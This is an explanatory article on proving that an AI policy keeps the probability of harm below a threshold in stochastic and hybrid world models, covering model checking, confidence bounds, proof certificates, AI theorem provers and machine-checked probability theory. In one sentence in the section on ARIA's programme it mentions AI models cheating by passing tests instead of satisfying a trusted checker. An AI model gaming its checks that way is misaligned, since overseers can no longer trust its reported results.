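# Proving that an AI policy keeps the probability of harm below a threshold in stochastic and hybrid models

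## The statement to be proved: a policy, a random environment and a limit on harm

A harm bound is a proved upper limit on the probability that a system enters a dangerous state within a stated time. Engineers have long worked to such limits. Technical standards for safety-critical equipment use safety integrity levels, which set an acceptable probability or rate of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) lists airbags, pacemakers, satellites and railway infrastructure among the systems whose reliability researchers have analysed with a mathematical model. In probabilistic model checking, the method it surveys, a person writes a property in a formal logic and an algorithm computes the probability that the property holds in the model. The method goes back to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct.

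Some AI researchers want guarantees of the same form for AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a line of research. The main novelty is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action from what it observes. An engineer can read the rule inside an airbag controller, but an AI system's policy may be a large neural network that nobody can read as a set of instructions, and the proof has to cover whatever that network does. The proof applies to a world model, a mathematical description of the environment and how it responds to the policy's actions. It does not show that the real environment behaves the same way.

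### The target statement

Write $X_t$ for the state of the world model at time $t$, $\pi$ for the policy, $S_0$ for the set of permitted starting states and $H$ for the harm set, the states that count as harm. The statement that needs a proof is

$$\text{for every } s_0 \in S_0:\qquad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s_0}\big(X_t \in H \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

From every permitted starting state, the probability that the policy brings the world model into the harm set within the horizon $T$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

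"For every" is outside the probability, so the limit must hold from each starting state, not just on average. A policy that always causes harm from one starting state in a million, and never from the others, would meet an average limit of one in a million but fail this one. "For some $t$" is inside the probability, so the event is a visit to the harm set at any time up to $T$, which is at least as likely as being there at one particular time.

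A small case shows all the parts at work. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, use a heated room as the running example of their survey. With their numbers (−1 °C outside, a heater at 50 °C) the temperature $x$ changes from one step to the next by

$$x_{k+1} = (0.6 - 0.5\,u_k)\,x_k + 25\,u_k - 0.4 + 0.6\,w_k ,$$

where $u_k$ is the heater setting, here between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is random noise with a standard normal distribution. Let the harm set be every temperature below 17 °C or above 23 °C, and let the policy be $u = (20.4 - 0.6x)/(25 - 0.5x)$. Substituting this into the equation makes the expected next temperature exactly 20 °C, whatever $x$ was. The next temperature is therefore normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 0.6, and the edge of the harm set lies five standard deviations away, which gives a chance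 of harm of about $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per step. Over 100 steps the chances add up to at most $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$. So the target statement holds for every start between 17 °C and 23 °C, with $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$.

That proof is complete, and it is short only because this policy removes all effect of the previous temperature, which few policies do. The example also shows why the statement must include a horizon. The noise never stops, so the room will eventually leave the permitted range. The probability that it has done so passes one half after about 1.2 million steps and tends to 1, so no limit below 1 would hold without a horizon.

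### Kinds of world model

The simplest random model is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which don't depend on earlier states. For example, a pump that works today and has a one in a thousand chance of failing tomorrow can be modelled as a Markov chain with two states, working and failed. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the harm probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that reach $H$ within $T$ steps. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a Markov chain model that researchers at ABB built for an industrial control system with more than 100 components.

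A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions to a Markov chain. The action chosen in each state sets the transition probabilities, as when a delivery robot in a hospital chooses between a short corridor full of people and a long empty one. Once a policy fixes the choice in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain. If the policy also uses past observations, the modeller includes them in the state. Choices can also be left open to represent another driver, an attacker or a human operator, for whom there may be no believable probabilities. The modeller then lists the possible behaviours without weighting them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for people, because they doubt anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and legibly. The harm bound must then hold for every listed behaviour.

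A continuous-time Markov chain still has separate states, but it can move between them at any moment, after a random delay that follows an exponential distribution. With this distribution, the time already spent waiting does not affect how much longer the wait will be. For example, a server might break down once every thousand hours on average and take two hours on average to repair.

Quantities such as position and temperature change smoothly, and for them the usual model is a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

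$$dx = f(x,u)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW .$$

The drift $f$ is the steady part of the motion under action $u$. The term $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose successive increments are independent and normally distributed. One example is an aircraft that holds its course while the wind pushes it about. In the continuous-time part of their survey, Lavaei and colleagues require $f$ and $\sigma$ to change at a limited rate as their arguments change (the Lipschitz condition). This standard assumption ensures a unique solution.

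The state of a stochastic hybrid system is a pair $(q, x)$, where $q$ is a discrete mode and $x$ is a vector of continuous quantities, whose number may differ between modes. Randomness can enter through the continuous motion, the jumps between modes, or both. The heated room becomes a hybrid system if a thermostat switches the heater on at one temperature and off at another. Another example in the survey is the prediction of aircraft conflicts. The model switches between diffusions according to the flight plan, and the aim is to find the probability that the aircraft enters an unsafe region or comes too close to another. Most AI systems that control physical equipment fit this model, because the software changes in steps while the equipment moves smoothly.

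For such systems, the harm probability rarely has a formula. Lavaei and colleagues sort the available methods into two families. Some replace the system with a finite MDP and bound the resulting error. Others use a function of the state, such as a barrier function, to bound the harm probability without computing it. Most of the work they survey is in discrete time. A discrete-time bound covers only the sampled moments, so it does not count a room that overheats between two steps and cools before the next one.

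### Estimates, confidence bounds and proved bounds

Simulation is much easier than proof and can also estimate the harm probability. If $k$ of $n$ independent simulated runs of the world model under the policy enter the harm set, the estimate is $k/n$. This fraction alone does not show how large its error might be. With a 95% upper confidence bound, the calculated limit would lie above the true probability in at least 95% of many repetitions of the whole experiment. A particular limit can therefore be too low by chance, whereas a proved bound always holds in the world model.

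The simulation approach is called statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many of its tools do not deliver the confidence they report. They call a procedure sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever the true value is. Intervals that rest on the central limit theorem are not sound. For example, after ten runs without harm, the textbook interval is from 0 to 0, which excludes any chance of harm even though harm may only be rare.

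Among the sound methods they recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, and for a clean record its upper limit takes one line to derive. If the true harm probability is $p$, then $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The values of $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time are those above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n} ,$$

since $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Zero failures in a thousand runs thus support a limit of about three in a thousand. A limit of one in a million needs about three million clean runs, and one in a billion needs three billion. A two-sided interval raises the factor from 3 to about 3.7, and a single failure along the way raises the one-sided factor to about 4.7. The choice of method matters too. The Okamoto bound, which Budde and colleagues describe as widespread and wasteful, would need about 1.8 trillion runs to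 pin the probability down to within one in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to road testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, and so "probably" fails less than once per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, because a vehicle that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of driving the first million without a failure. At 95% confidence, the record supports only an upper limit of three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the inference no longer holds if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around such vehicles.

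When three million clean runs come from a simulator, the 95% confidence applies to the probability of harm in that simulator, and any flaw in the simulator is present in every run. A proved bound has the same weakness because it is also relative to a world model. But it covers a whole continuum of starting states, while each batch of runs covers one starting state or one way of drawing them at random. It also covers every behaviour that the world model leaves open, whereas a simulator has to pick one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the statistical method works best on models without such open choices. A proof also remains valid when a developer tries a thousand policies and keeps the one with the cleanest record, whereas the 95% confidence no longer holds unless the developer corrects for the search.

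Sampling needs almost no memory, however many states the model has, and Budde and colleagues report that it easily beats tools that explore the state space exhaustively in competitions that accept statistical answers. It will often be the sensible choice for a limit of one in a thousand on a single starting state. But the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, and the limits people have in mind for catastrophic harm are very small.

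### Certificates, checkers and proof assistants

A proof helps other people only if they can check it, and this matters most when the author of the proof is itself an AI system that they do not trust. The proof is usually supplied as a certificate, which is data that a simple program, the checker, can use to confirm the claimed bound. For the heated room, the certificate could consist of the heater formula and the constant $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$. The checker would confirm that the heater setting stays between 0 and 1, that the expected next temperature is 20 °C for every $x$ from 17 to 23, that a normal variable falls more than five standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, and that 100 times this constant is less than $\varepsilon$. These checks do not depend on how the formula was found. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a checker for mathematics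 in general. It accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from its axioms, and a small kernel inside it performs the final check.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) traces the division of labour between proving and checking to proof-carrying code, a 1997 proposal in which an untrusted supplier delivers a program with a proof that the program obeys the customer's safety policy, and the customer only checks the proof. The paper applies this scheme to individual actions of an AI agent. Each action comes with a short cryptographic certificate that the recipient can check without repeating the agent's computation.

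*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) names four conditions under which an accepted proof of safety makes the deployed system safe. One is that the checker accepts only genuine proofs, which is itself a claim about a program. Another is that the mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety. If someone types 7 °C instead of 17 °C in the definition of the harm set, the checker can accept a correct proof for a policy that lets a room get dangerously cold.

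### The definition of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safety using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the formal version, a policy maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model maps each state and action to a set of distributions over the next state and observation; a set with several members represents uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. A system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range.

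The target statement is a special case of the general definition, in which the number is the largest harm probability over all permitted starting states and all distributions in the sets, and the permissible range is from 0 to $\varepsilon$. The general definition is looser in that a verifier that only estimates can satisfy it, but it is more demanding in other respects. The world model must include every future effect that bears on the specification and overstate the danger where it cannot be exact, and the limits on risk should ideally come from collective deliberation.

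How much a verifier's answer is worth depends on its place on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. The lower levels consist of testing of increasing thoroughness, and Dalrymple and colleagues regard only the top three as sources of strong guarantees:

- At level 8 the verifier works through the possible cases and has a formula for how much of the state space it has covered, so that one can stop it at any time and know how much is left.
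- At level 9 it delivers a sound bound: the true probability of failure is no greater than the value it reports. A proof that failure is impossible belongs here as well.
- At level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read, understand and check.

The step from level 8 to level 9 is large. If 2% of the state space remains uncovered, the probability of harm may still be far above 2%, because the policy may spend most of its time in that uncovered part. Only levels 9 and 10 give a harm bound in the sense of the target statement. A 95% confidence limit does not, since up to one such limit in twenty is false. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, without level 10, because the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, and people need to understand that code but don't need to read the proof.

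### Harm compared with doing nothing

In some environments harm is likely whatever the AI system does. If a power grid has a 2% chance of a blackout this winter under any management, no policy can satisfy a limit of one in a million. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of a specification that caps the chance of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Write $\pi_0$ for the policy of doing nothing. The most direct reading replaces the target statement with

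$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s_0}(\text{harm by } T) \;-\; \Pr\nolimits^{\pi_0}_{s_0}(\text{harm by } T) \;\le\; \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } s_0 \in S_0 .$$

The proof now needs an upper bound on the first probability and a lower bound on the second. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so any policy that meets the absolute limit also meets the relative one. The comparison helps only if one can prove that inaction has a positive probability of harm.

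In a finite model with both policies fixed and no other open choices, this takes two probability calculations and a subtraction. Open choices make it harder because the two probabilities may depend on the same choice. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) studies properties that relate several such probabilities in one MDP. It gives an efficient algorithm for many variants and proves that others are computationally hard. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) treats the general form, which compares a weighted sum of reachability probabilities under several policies with a threshold. If the policies may use memory and randomness, the problem can take exponential time but stays manageable while a certain parameter is small. If each policy must pick one fixed action per state, the problem is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient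 general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

A difference of probabilities can also hide harm. A dosing policy might save one patient in a hundred who would have died and kill a different one in a hundred who would have lived, which leaves the difference at zero. Under the definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch in an appendix, the second group counts as harmed because their outcome is worse than a default level and another action would have led to a better one. A limit on harm in this sense bounds the probability that $\pi$ leads to harm in a case where $\pi_0$ would not have. Transition probabilities alone do not determine this probability, so the world model must also specify what would have happened to the same patient under the other policy, for example by running both policies on the same noise $w_k$. ARIA's wording fits either a limit of this kind or a limit on the difference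 of probabilities.

The result also depends on what "nothing" means. In the heated room, doing nothing leaves the heater off, and the temperature falls from 20 °C to about 11.6 °C in one step. Harm under $\pi_0$ is then practically certain, so the difference can hardly rise above zero and every policy passes, even one that runs the heater at full power and immediately overheats the room.

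## What AI theorem provers do, and what a harm bound asks for in addition

AI systems now prove very hard theorems in a form that proof assistants accept. A harm bound is also a theorem, so these systems can help prove one. But a harm bound differs from an olympiad problem in several ways, and better provers will remove only some of these differences.

### How an AI prover works

An AI prover starts from a theorem stated in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example in which $a$ and $b$ are natural numbers, the hypothesis is $a = b$, and the goal is $b = a$. Lean keeps a record, called the proof state, of what is known and what remains to be shown. Each command, or tactic, changes the proof state, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. In this example, a single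 tactic that reverses the equality in the hypothesis is enough. Lean then expands the tactics into a complete proof, which its kernel checks.

A language model can do the human part of this work. It reads the proof state and proposes a tactic, or it writes a whole proof at once. If Lean rejects the proposed tactic or proof, the model uses the error message in its next attempt. For harder theorems, provers usually split the goal into smaller lemmas and prove them separately.

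Lean checks proofs without human labour, so developers can also use its verdicts for training. Google DeepMind (2024) did so with AlphaProof, which couples a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier learned chess and Go through self-play. AlphaProof tries to prove many statements, and the proofs that Lean accepts become training data for its next version. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using the same loop to train a translator that turns informal mathematics into formal statements for the prover to attempt. A translation counts as correct if it has a proof and is as useful for proving other results as its informal counterpart.

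Users don't have to trust an AI theorem prover, because a checker would reject any supposed proof of a false claim. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes this in terms of probabilities. The prover finds a proof of a true claim with some probability that depends on the claim and the prover, and this probability is zero for a false claim. A failed search is harder to interpret, since the claim may be false or the prover may be too weak.

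### Results up to autumn 2026

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's system earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. A year later, ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached the gold level with formal proofs, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores with proofs in ordinary language, which people have to grade. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

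The Putnam competition for undergraduates is harder. Axiom (2026) reports that its AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 competition in Lean, 8 of them within the exam time. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that one of the proofs took 110 minutes and has 652 lines. PutnamBench collects 672 formal problems from the competition. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the Aleph prover had solved 637 of them by December 2025 and all 672 by August 2026. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems with full marks on the public leaderboard at the end of September.

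Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. This matters less than usual for formal proofs, because anyone with the proof file can rerun the checker. Readers still have to trust the companies about the running time, the cost and the absence of human help.

In other tests, outsiders do the grading. On Lean's leaderboard, the organisers review every problem statement, and a submission counts only if a program called comparator accepts it. The organisers wanted most of the problems to be beyond publicly available models at launch. The leader in an early copy of the table had solved 45 problems; AxiomProver now leads with 264, on a larger set. Epoch AI describes another such test, ProofBench, which the evaluation company Vals AI runs on 100 private problems, some in probability theory.

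AI provers are also used in research. Axiom told Axios that five leading journals have accepted papers with proofs from its system and text by human authors (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). The company's founding mathematician, Ken Ono, says the system has sometimes solved an open problem on its own in about 24 hours.

Software verification is closer to harm bounds. *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*, from Logical Intelligence, claims a score of 100% on Verina, a benchmark for verified programs, and says the benchmark's authors confirmed it. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to verify more than thirty published algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, including one that tests whether a network stays connected after losing any two nodes. So weak provers are not the obstacle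 to using AI to prove harm bounds.

### The statement contains the world model and the policy

Scientific American points out that, with a formal proof, a mathematician only needs to understand the terms in the theorem statement. This is usually a small task. For example, one problem on Lean's leaderboard is the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which says that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction has dimension 3. Its formal statement takes one line, and the leaderboard's organisers ask for problems that need at most "a page or so of additional setup" beyond Lean's library.

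The statement of a harm bound contains the whole world model and the whole policy. If the policy is a neural network with a million weights, the statement includes all of them. Someone also has to write this statement. *SCOPE* (2026) observes that most work on AI provers for programs assumes an existing formal specification, a language made for the verifier, or direct feedback from the proof state.

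An AI system can draft the statement, but the checker cannot verify that the draft means what its reader thinks it means. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, collected cases in which an AI translation into Lean changed the meaning of a theorem or proof. One case is OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the English one, so Lean's acceptance does not confirm the English argument. They also show theoretically that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation in every case. People can still check a particular translation, but for a harm bound they have to compare it with a physical environment, which is harder than comparing it with English text.

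### The claim may be false, or the certificate may have the wrong form

Competition problems have solutions, and Lean's organisers prefer problems with a published informal proof. By contrast, an engineer who asks for a harm bound often does not know whether the bound is true.

In the heated room, the claim for 100 steps is true with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ but false with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, since the chance of harm is about $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$. No other heater formula would lower this chance, because the policy already aims at the middle of the permitted range, where the chance of leaving it is smallest. The engineer has to accept a larger $\varepsilon$, shorten the horizon to 17 steps or reduce the noise. A good prover could save the engineer time by proving that the harm probability is above $10^{-5}$.

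A true claim can also be out of reach of a given form of certificate. Suppose that the prover may only use even powers of the distance from 20 °C, scaled so that the edge of the harm set is at 1. Such a function is never negative and is at least 1 on the harm set, so its expected value after one step is an upper bound on the chance of harm in that step. This expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x_{k+1}-20}{3}\right)^{2m}\right] \;=\; \frac{1\cdot 3\cdot 5\cdots(2m-1)}{25^{m}} .$$

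For the square ($m = 1$) the bound is 0.04, about 70,000 times the true chance per step. Higher powers tighten the bound until $m = 12$, where it is $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$, and loosen it again beyond $m = 13$. Over 100 steps the best bound is $5.3 \times 10^{-4}$, so none of these functions can prove the claim with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, although a direct estimate of the normal distribution's tails proves it in a few lines. A skilled prover would notice this and switch to another form.

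### Millions of inequalities

The 652-line Putnam proof uses 561 tactics. A certificate for a finite model typically assigns a number to each state, and the checker must confirm an inequality for each one. With ten million states, a proof with one tactic per inequality would use almost 18,000 times as many tactics as the Putnam proof. In a continuous model, the inequality must hold at infinitely many points. A common approach is to divide the region into small boxes and prove the inequality on each box, but dividing each of six axes into 100 intervals gives $10^{12}$ boxes.

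Size makes even ordinary programs harder to verify. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* reports that a complete program can fail to verify although each of its proof obligations passes on its own.

An insight sometimes removes most of the cases, for instance when a model is symmetric or one formula covers a whole region. Trained neural networks rarely allow this. Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". ARIA's programme aims to use certificates that an AI system finds by training and a small trusted program checks. A prover can also show once that the checking program is correct. The program can then work through the inequalities without a written proof line for each, though the computer still has to do the arithmetic.

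### No algorithm settles every case

Reachability is the question of whether a system can enter a given set of states. It is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

The usual argument that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems is that they can simulate a computer. A few continuous variables store the memory as the digits of numbers, the modes represent the lines of a program, and the jumps carry out the instructions. If the harm set is the mode in which the program halts, an algorithm that decides reachability would also decide whether any given program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Reachability is a special case of the target statement, which, without noise and with $\varepsilon = 0$, is the claim that the harm set is unreachable. A time horizon alone does not remove the difficulty, since some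 models allow jumps in ever quicker succession and can fit an endless computation into one second. If the number of jumps is also limited, the argument fails, because one can check whether a program halts within that many steps by running it.

Mathematics as a whole is undecidable in the same sense, yet AI provers do well in it. Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but a particular system may still have a short proof. The practical response is to guess and check. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works backwards through a model to find the conditions under which a controller can succeed. The program computes these conditions exactly for simple assignments. For loops, continuous motion and open choices, where exact computation is computationally demanding or impossible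 in general, a language model proposes the condition and a solver or proof assistant checks it.

### Models change, and time is short

Unlike the Kakeya theorem, a harm bound is proved for one policy in one world model, and it may no longer apply if conditions change. If the temperature outside the heated room falls from −1 °C to −6 °C, the same heater formula gives an expected next temperature of 18 °C instead of 20 °C, and the chance of harm per step rises from less than one in a million to nearly 5%. The old proof is still correct for the model it used, but that model no longer describes the room.

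Here a more general theorem helps. With $\theta$ for the outside temperature, the policy

$$u = \frac{20 - 0.4\,\theta - 0.6\,x}{25 - 0.5\,x}$$

keeps the expected temperature at 20 °C, and the heater setting stays between 0 and 1 for every $\theta$ from −16 °C to 15 °C. One proof covers all these cases, provided that the policy knows $\theta$. Kabra and colleagues prove theorems of this kind, with symbols for quantities such as the weight of a train. It is much harder to see what general theorem would cover a neural network before and after retraining, when all its weights may have changed. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) notes that proof assistants already confront programmers with this problem, since a change in the code or the specification can mean that they have to repair the proof.

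A new proof also takes time. Aleph needed about six hours and $74 per Putnam problem on average. A car that chooses an action ten times a second makes more than 200,000 choices in six hours. Faster provers will shorten the wait, but nobody can predict when a search will end, so a system that needs an answer by a deadline must have a safe fallback action in case the search hasn't finished.

### A trial on hybrid systems

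Kabra and colleagues tested a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, on verifying hybrid systems. They used it with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for such systems, on five problems that KeYmaera X's existing automation could not solve. The problems concern predator and prey populations, a train with air brakes, the temperature of a chemical reaction, the coolant of a nuclear power plant, and the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear example.

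GPT-5 first analyses the model and then proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong, and the next attempt starts from this summary. The system proved all five theorems this way, but only two when it received the full list of earlier attempts instead of a summary. Each problem had a budget of $24 and eight runs, split into two batches of four parallel runs. A successful batch cost $2 to $7 and took 17 to 47 minutes. The researchers report that a human expert had spent three days on the coolant proof.

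In the predator–prey problem, a forest department can add animals at unpredictable intervals and must keep both populations above a minimum indefinitely. The equations have an equilibrium, a pair of population sizes that stay constant. If neither population starts above its equilibrium size, the department can raise both to that size and do so again at every opportunity. The difficulty is that the usual proof rule for such equations does not apply directly to the equilibrium. GPT-5 found a rarer rule that reduces the claim to polynomial equations a standard solver can confirm, and completed the proof in 49 lines.

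In a second experiment, the system had to find both the controllers and the conditions under which they work. It solved four of the five cases with a budget of $10 per case, while the only earlier tool general enough for the task solved none.

This is good evidence that AI provers can handle continuous motion mixed with discrete decisions, even though few KeYmaera X proofs are available online for them to learn from. AI models newer than GPT-5 would probably do better. But the researchers chose only five problems, each with a handwritten model and a solution that a person can explain in a paragraph. None of the handwritten models contains probabilities. An opponent makes the uncertain choices, and the theorem is that the controller can win whatever the opponent does. This corresponds to a harm bound with $\varepsilon = 0$, which is unattainable in the heated room and wherever else the noise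 is unbounded. There seem to be no published trials like this yet on MDPs, probabilistic programs or stochastic hybrid systems.

### How far better provers would help

The optimistic view is that most of the remaining obstacles are tasks for a prover. A strong one could write the probability theory that today's formal libraries lack, guess certificates that no person would find, and prove general theorems that turn each later harm bound into a routine calculation. The speed of recent progress makes this plausible.

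ARIA acted on a similar expectation when its Safeguarded AI programme dropped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive "soon by default". Ammann reports that the programme moved the £18 million it had reserved for fine-tuning AI models to its work on tools. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use these tools in training, because cheating is harder when a model's output must satisfy a trusted kernel than when it only has to pass tests.

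The programme now funds what ARIA sees as missing: a common language for discrete, continuous and random models, and ways to store and check proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall. A firewall is a program with discrete states, so it avoids most of the difficulties of a noisy physical environment.

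A more skilled prover would help most with the search: finding the right form of certificate, filling gaps in the library, generalising a proof so that it still holds after a change, and discovering early that a claim is false. It would also shrink some large calculations and speed up most proofs. But even a perfect prover could not prove $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ for the heated room, decide every reachability question or avoid the computing time needed for the final check. It also could not settle by proof whether the model fits the real environment or whether $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine most carefully.

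## How much of the needed probability theory has been machine-checked

A prover can only work with concepts defined in the proof assistant's language. The heated room in discrete time requires little in Lean beyond the normal distribution. In continuous time, a harm bound cannot be stated until the library defines random paths, because the bound concerns the probability that a random path enters a set at any of infinitely many moments. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) treats writing a formal statement and proving it as separate tasks, and a missing definition prevents someone from even writing the statement.

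Lean's definitions come mostly from Mathlib, a library that its users maintain. A harm bound for a continuous-time model needs nine ingredients, which had reached the following state by November 2026:

| Ingredient | What it supplies | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure theory | probabilities and expectations on continuous state spaces | in Mathlib | in place |
| Markov kernels | the random step from each state to the next | in Mathlib, about 10,000 lines by October 2025 | Markov chains and MDPs, 2017 |
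| Infinite products | one probability distribution over whole sequences or paths | 2025 | 2012 |
| Martingales and stopping times | bounds that hold at a random moment, such as the first entry into the harm set | discrete time 2023, continuous time by June 2026 | discrete and continuous time |
| Brownian motion | continuous random noise | November 2025 | in progress in late 2025 |
| Itô integral and formula | calculus with that noise | June 2026, extended by November | none known in June 2026 |
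| Solutions of SDEs | the process that the model describes | November 2026, with a gap for long horizons | none known in June 2026 |
| Dynkin's formula | the expected change of a function up to a stopping time | only for Brownian motion at a fixed time | none known in June 2026 |
| Jump processes | sudden changes of state | assumed, constructed only without jumps | no SDEs with jumps known in June 2026 |

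### From single steps to whole sequences

A Markov kernel is the transition rule of a Markov chain. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, gives a weather example in which the next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. Composing the kernel with itself gives the two-day forecast, so the probability of good weather two days after a good day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. If the states form a continuum, Lean also requires a proof that the probabilities vary regularly enough with the state to be integrated.

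Composing the kernels covers any fixed number of steps. For a process with no last step, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines the kernels into one probability distribution over infinite sequences. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) made the theorem available in Lean. Johannes Hölzl had already formalised Markov chains and MDPs in Isabelle in 2017.

A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. For a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present value. A stopping time is a moment that an observer can recognise when it arrives. The first entry into the harm set is a stopping time, but the last exit is not, because recognising it would require knowing that the process will never return. Harm bounds combine these concepts. If a supermartingale starts small and is large on the harm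 set, the process is unlikely to reach that set.

### Brownian motion

In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) had to prove that a process with the required properties exists. They begin with the distribution of Brownian motion's values at any finite list of times. This distribution is jointly normal with mean zero, and the covariance of the values at times $s$ and $t$ is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. They then use Kolmogorov's extension theorem to combine these distributions into one distribution over all functions of time.

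That distribution is still too coarse for a harm bound. It assigns probabilities only to events that depend on countably many moments, and "the path enters the harm set at some moment" depends on all of them. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem solves this problem. Because the increments satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,|B_t-B_s|^4 = 3\,(t-s)^2 ,$$

one can adjust the process, with probability zero of changing its value at any given time, so that every path is continuous. A continuous path that enters an open set is also inside it at some rational moment, so countably many moments are enough and the harm event has a probability.

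The project began with two researchers and then opened to volunteers, who worked from a detailed plan of small lemmas. The formal proof exposed small errors, including a constant in a published lemma that was correct only in the case its proof had covered. Isabelle has had a version of the extension theorem since 2012 and of the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem since 2025. Degenne and colleagues left the strong Markov property for later. This property means that Brownian motion starts afresh at a stopping time, such as the random moment when a thermostat switches.

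### The Itô integral and Itô's formula

The noise term $\sigma\,dW$ in an SDE can't be defined by ordinary integration, because Brownian paths are too rough. To define the Itô integral, we cut time into short intervals, multiply the integrand's value at the start of each interval by the change in Brownian motion over it, add up the products, and take the limit as the intervals shrink. Using the starting value ensures that the integrand never depends on future noise.

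Itô's formula is the chain rule for this integral:

$$f(B_T)-f(B_0)=\int_0^T f'(B_s)\,dB_s+\frac12\int_0^T f''(B_s)\,ds .$$

The second term, which ordinary calculus lacks, appears because the sum of the squared increments of Brownian motion tends to $T$ rather than zero as the intervals shrink. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, 2026) proves this by showing that, over $n$ equal intervals, the sum has mean $T$ and variance $2T^2/n$. With $T=1$ and 10,000 intervals, the sum is typically within about 0.014 of 1.

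The June 2026 development has about 7,900 lines and, to its author's knowledge, contains the first machine-checked proof of Itô's formula. This version of the formula requires the first three derivatives of $f$ to be bounded, which excludes $f(x)=x^2$, whose derivative $2x$ is unbounded. The restriction was awkward for safety proofs because the squared distance from a target is one of the simplest functions for bounding the chance of harm.

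### Exit times and Dynkin's formula

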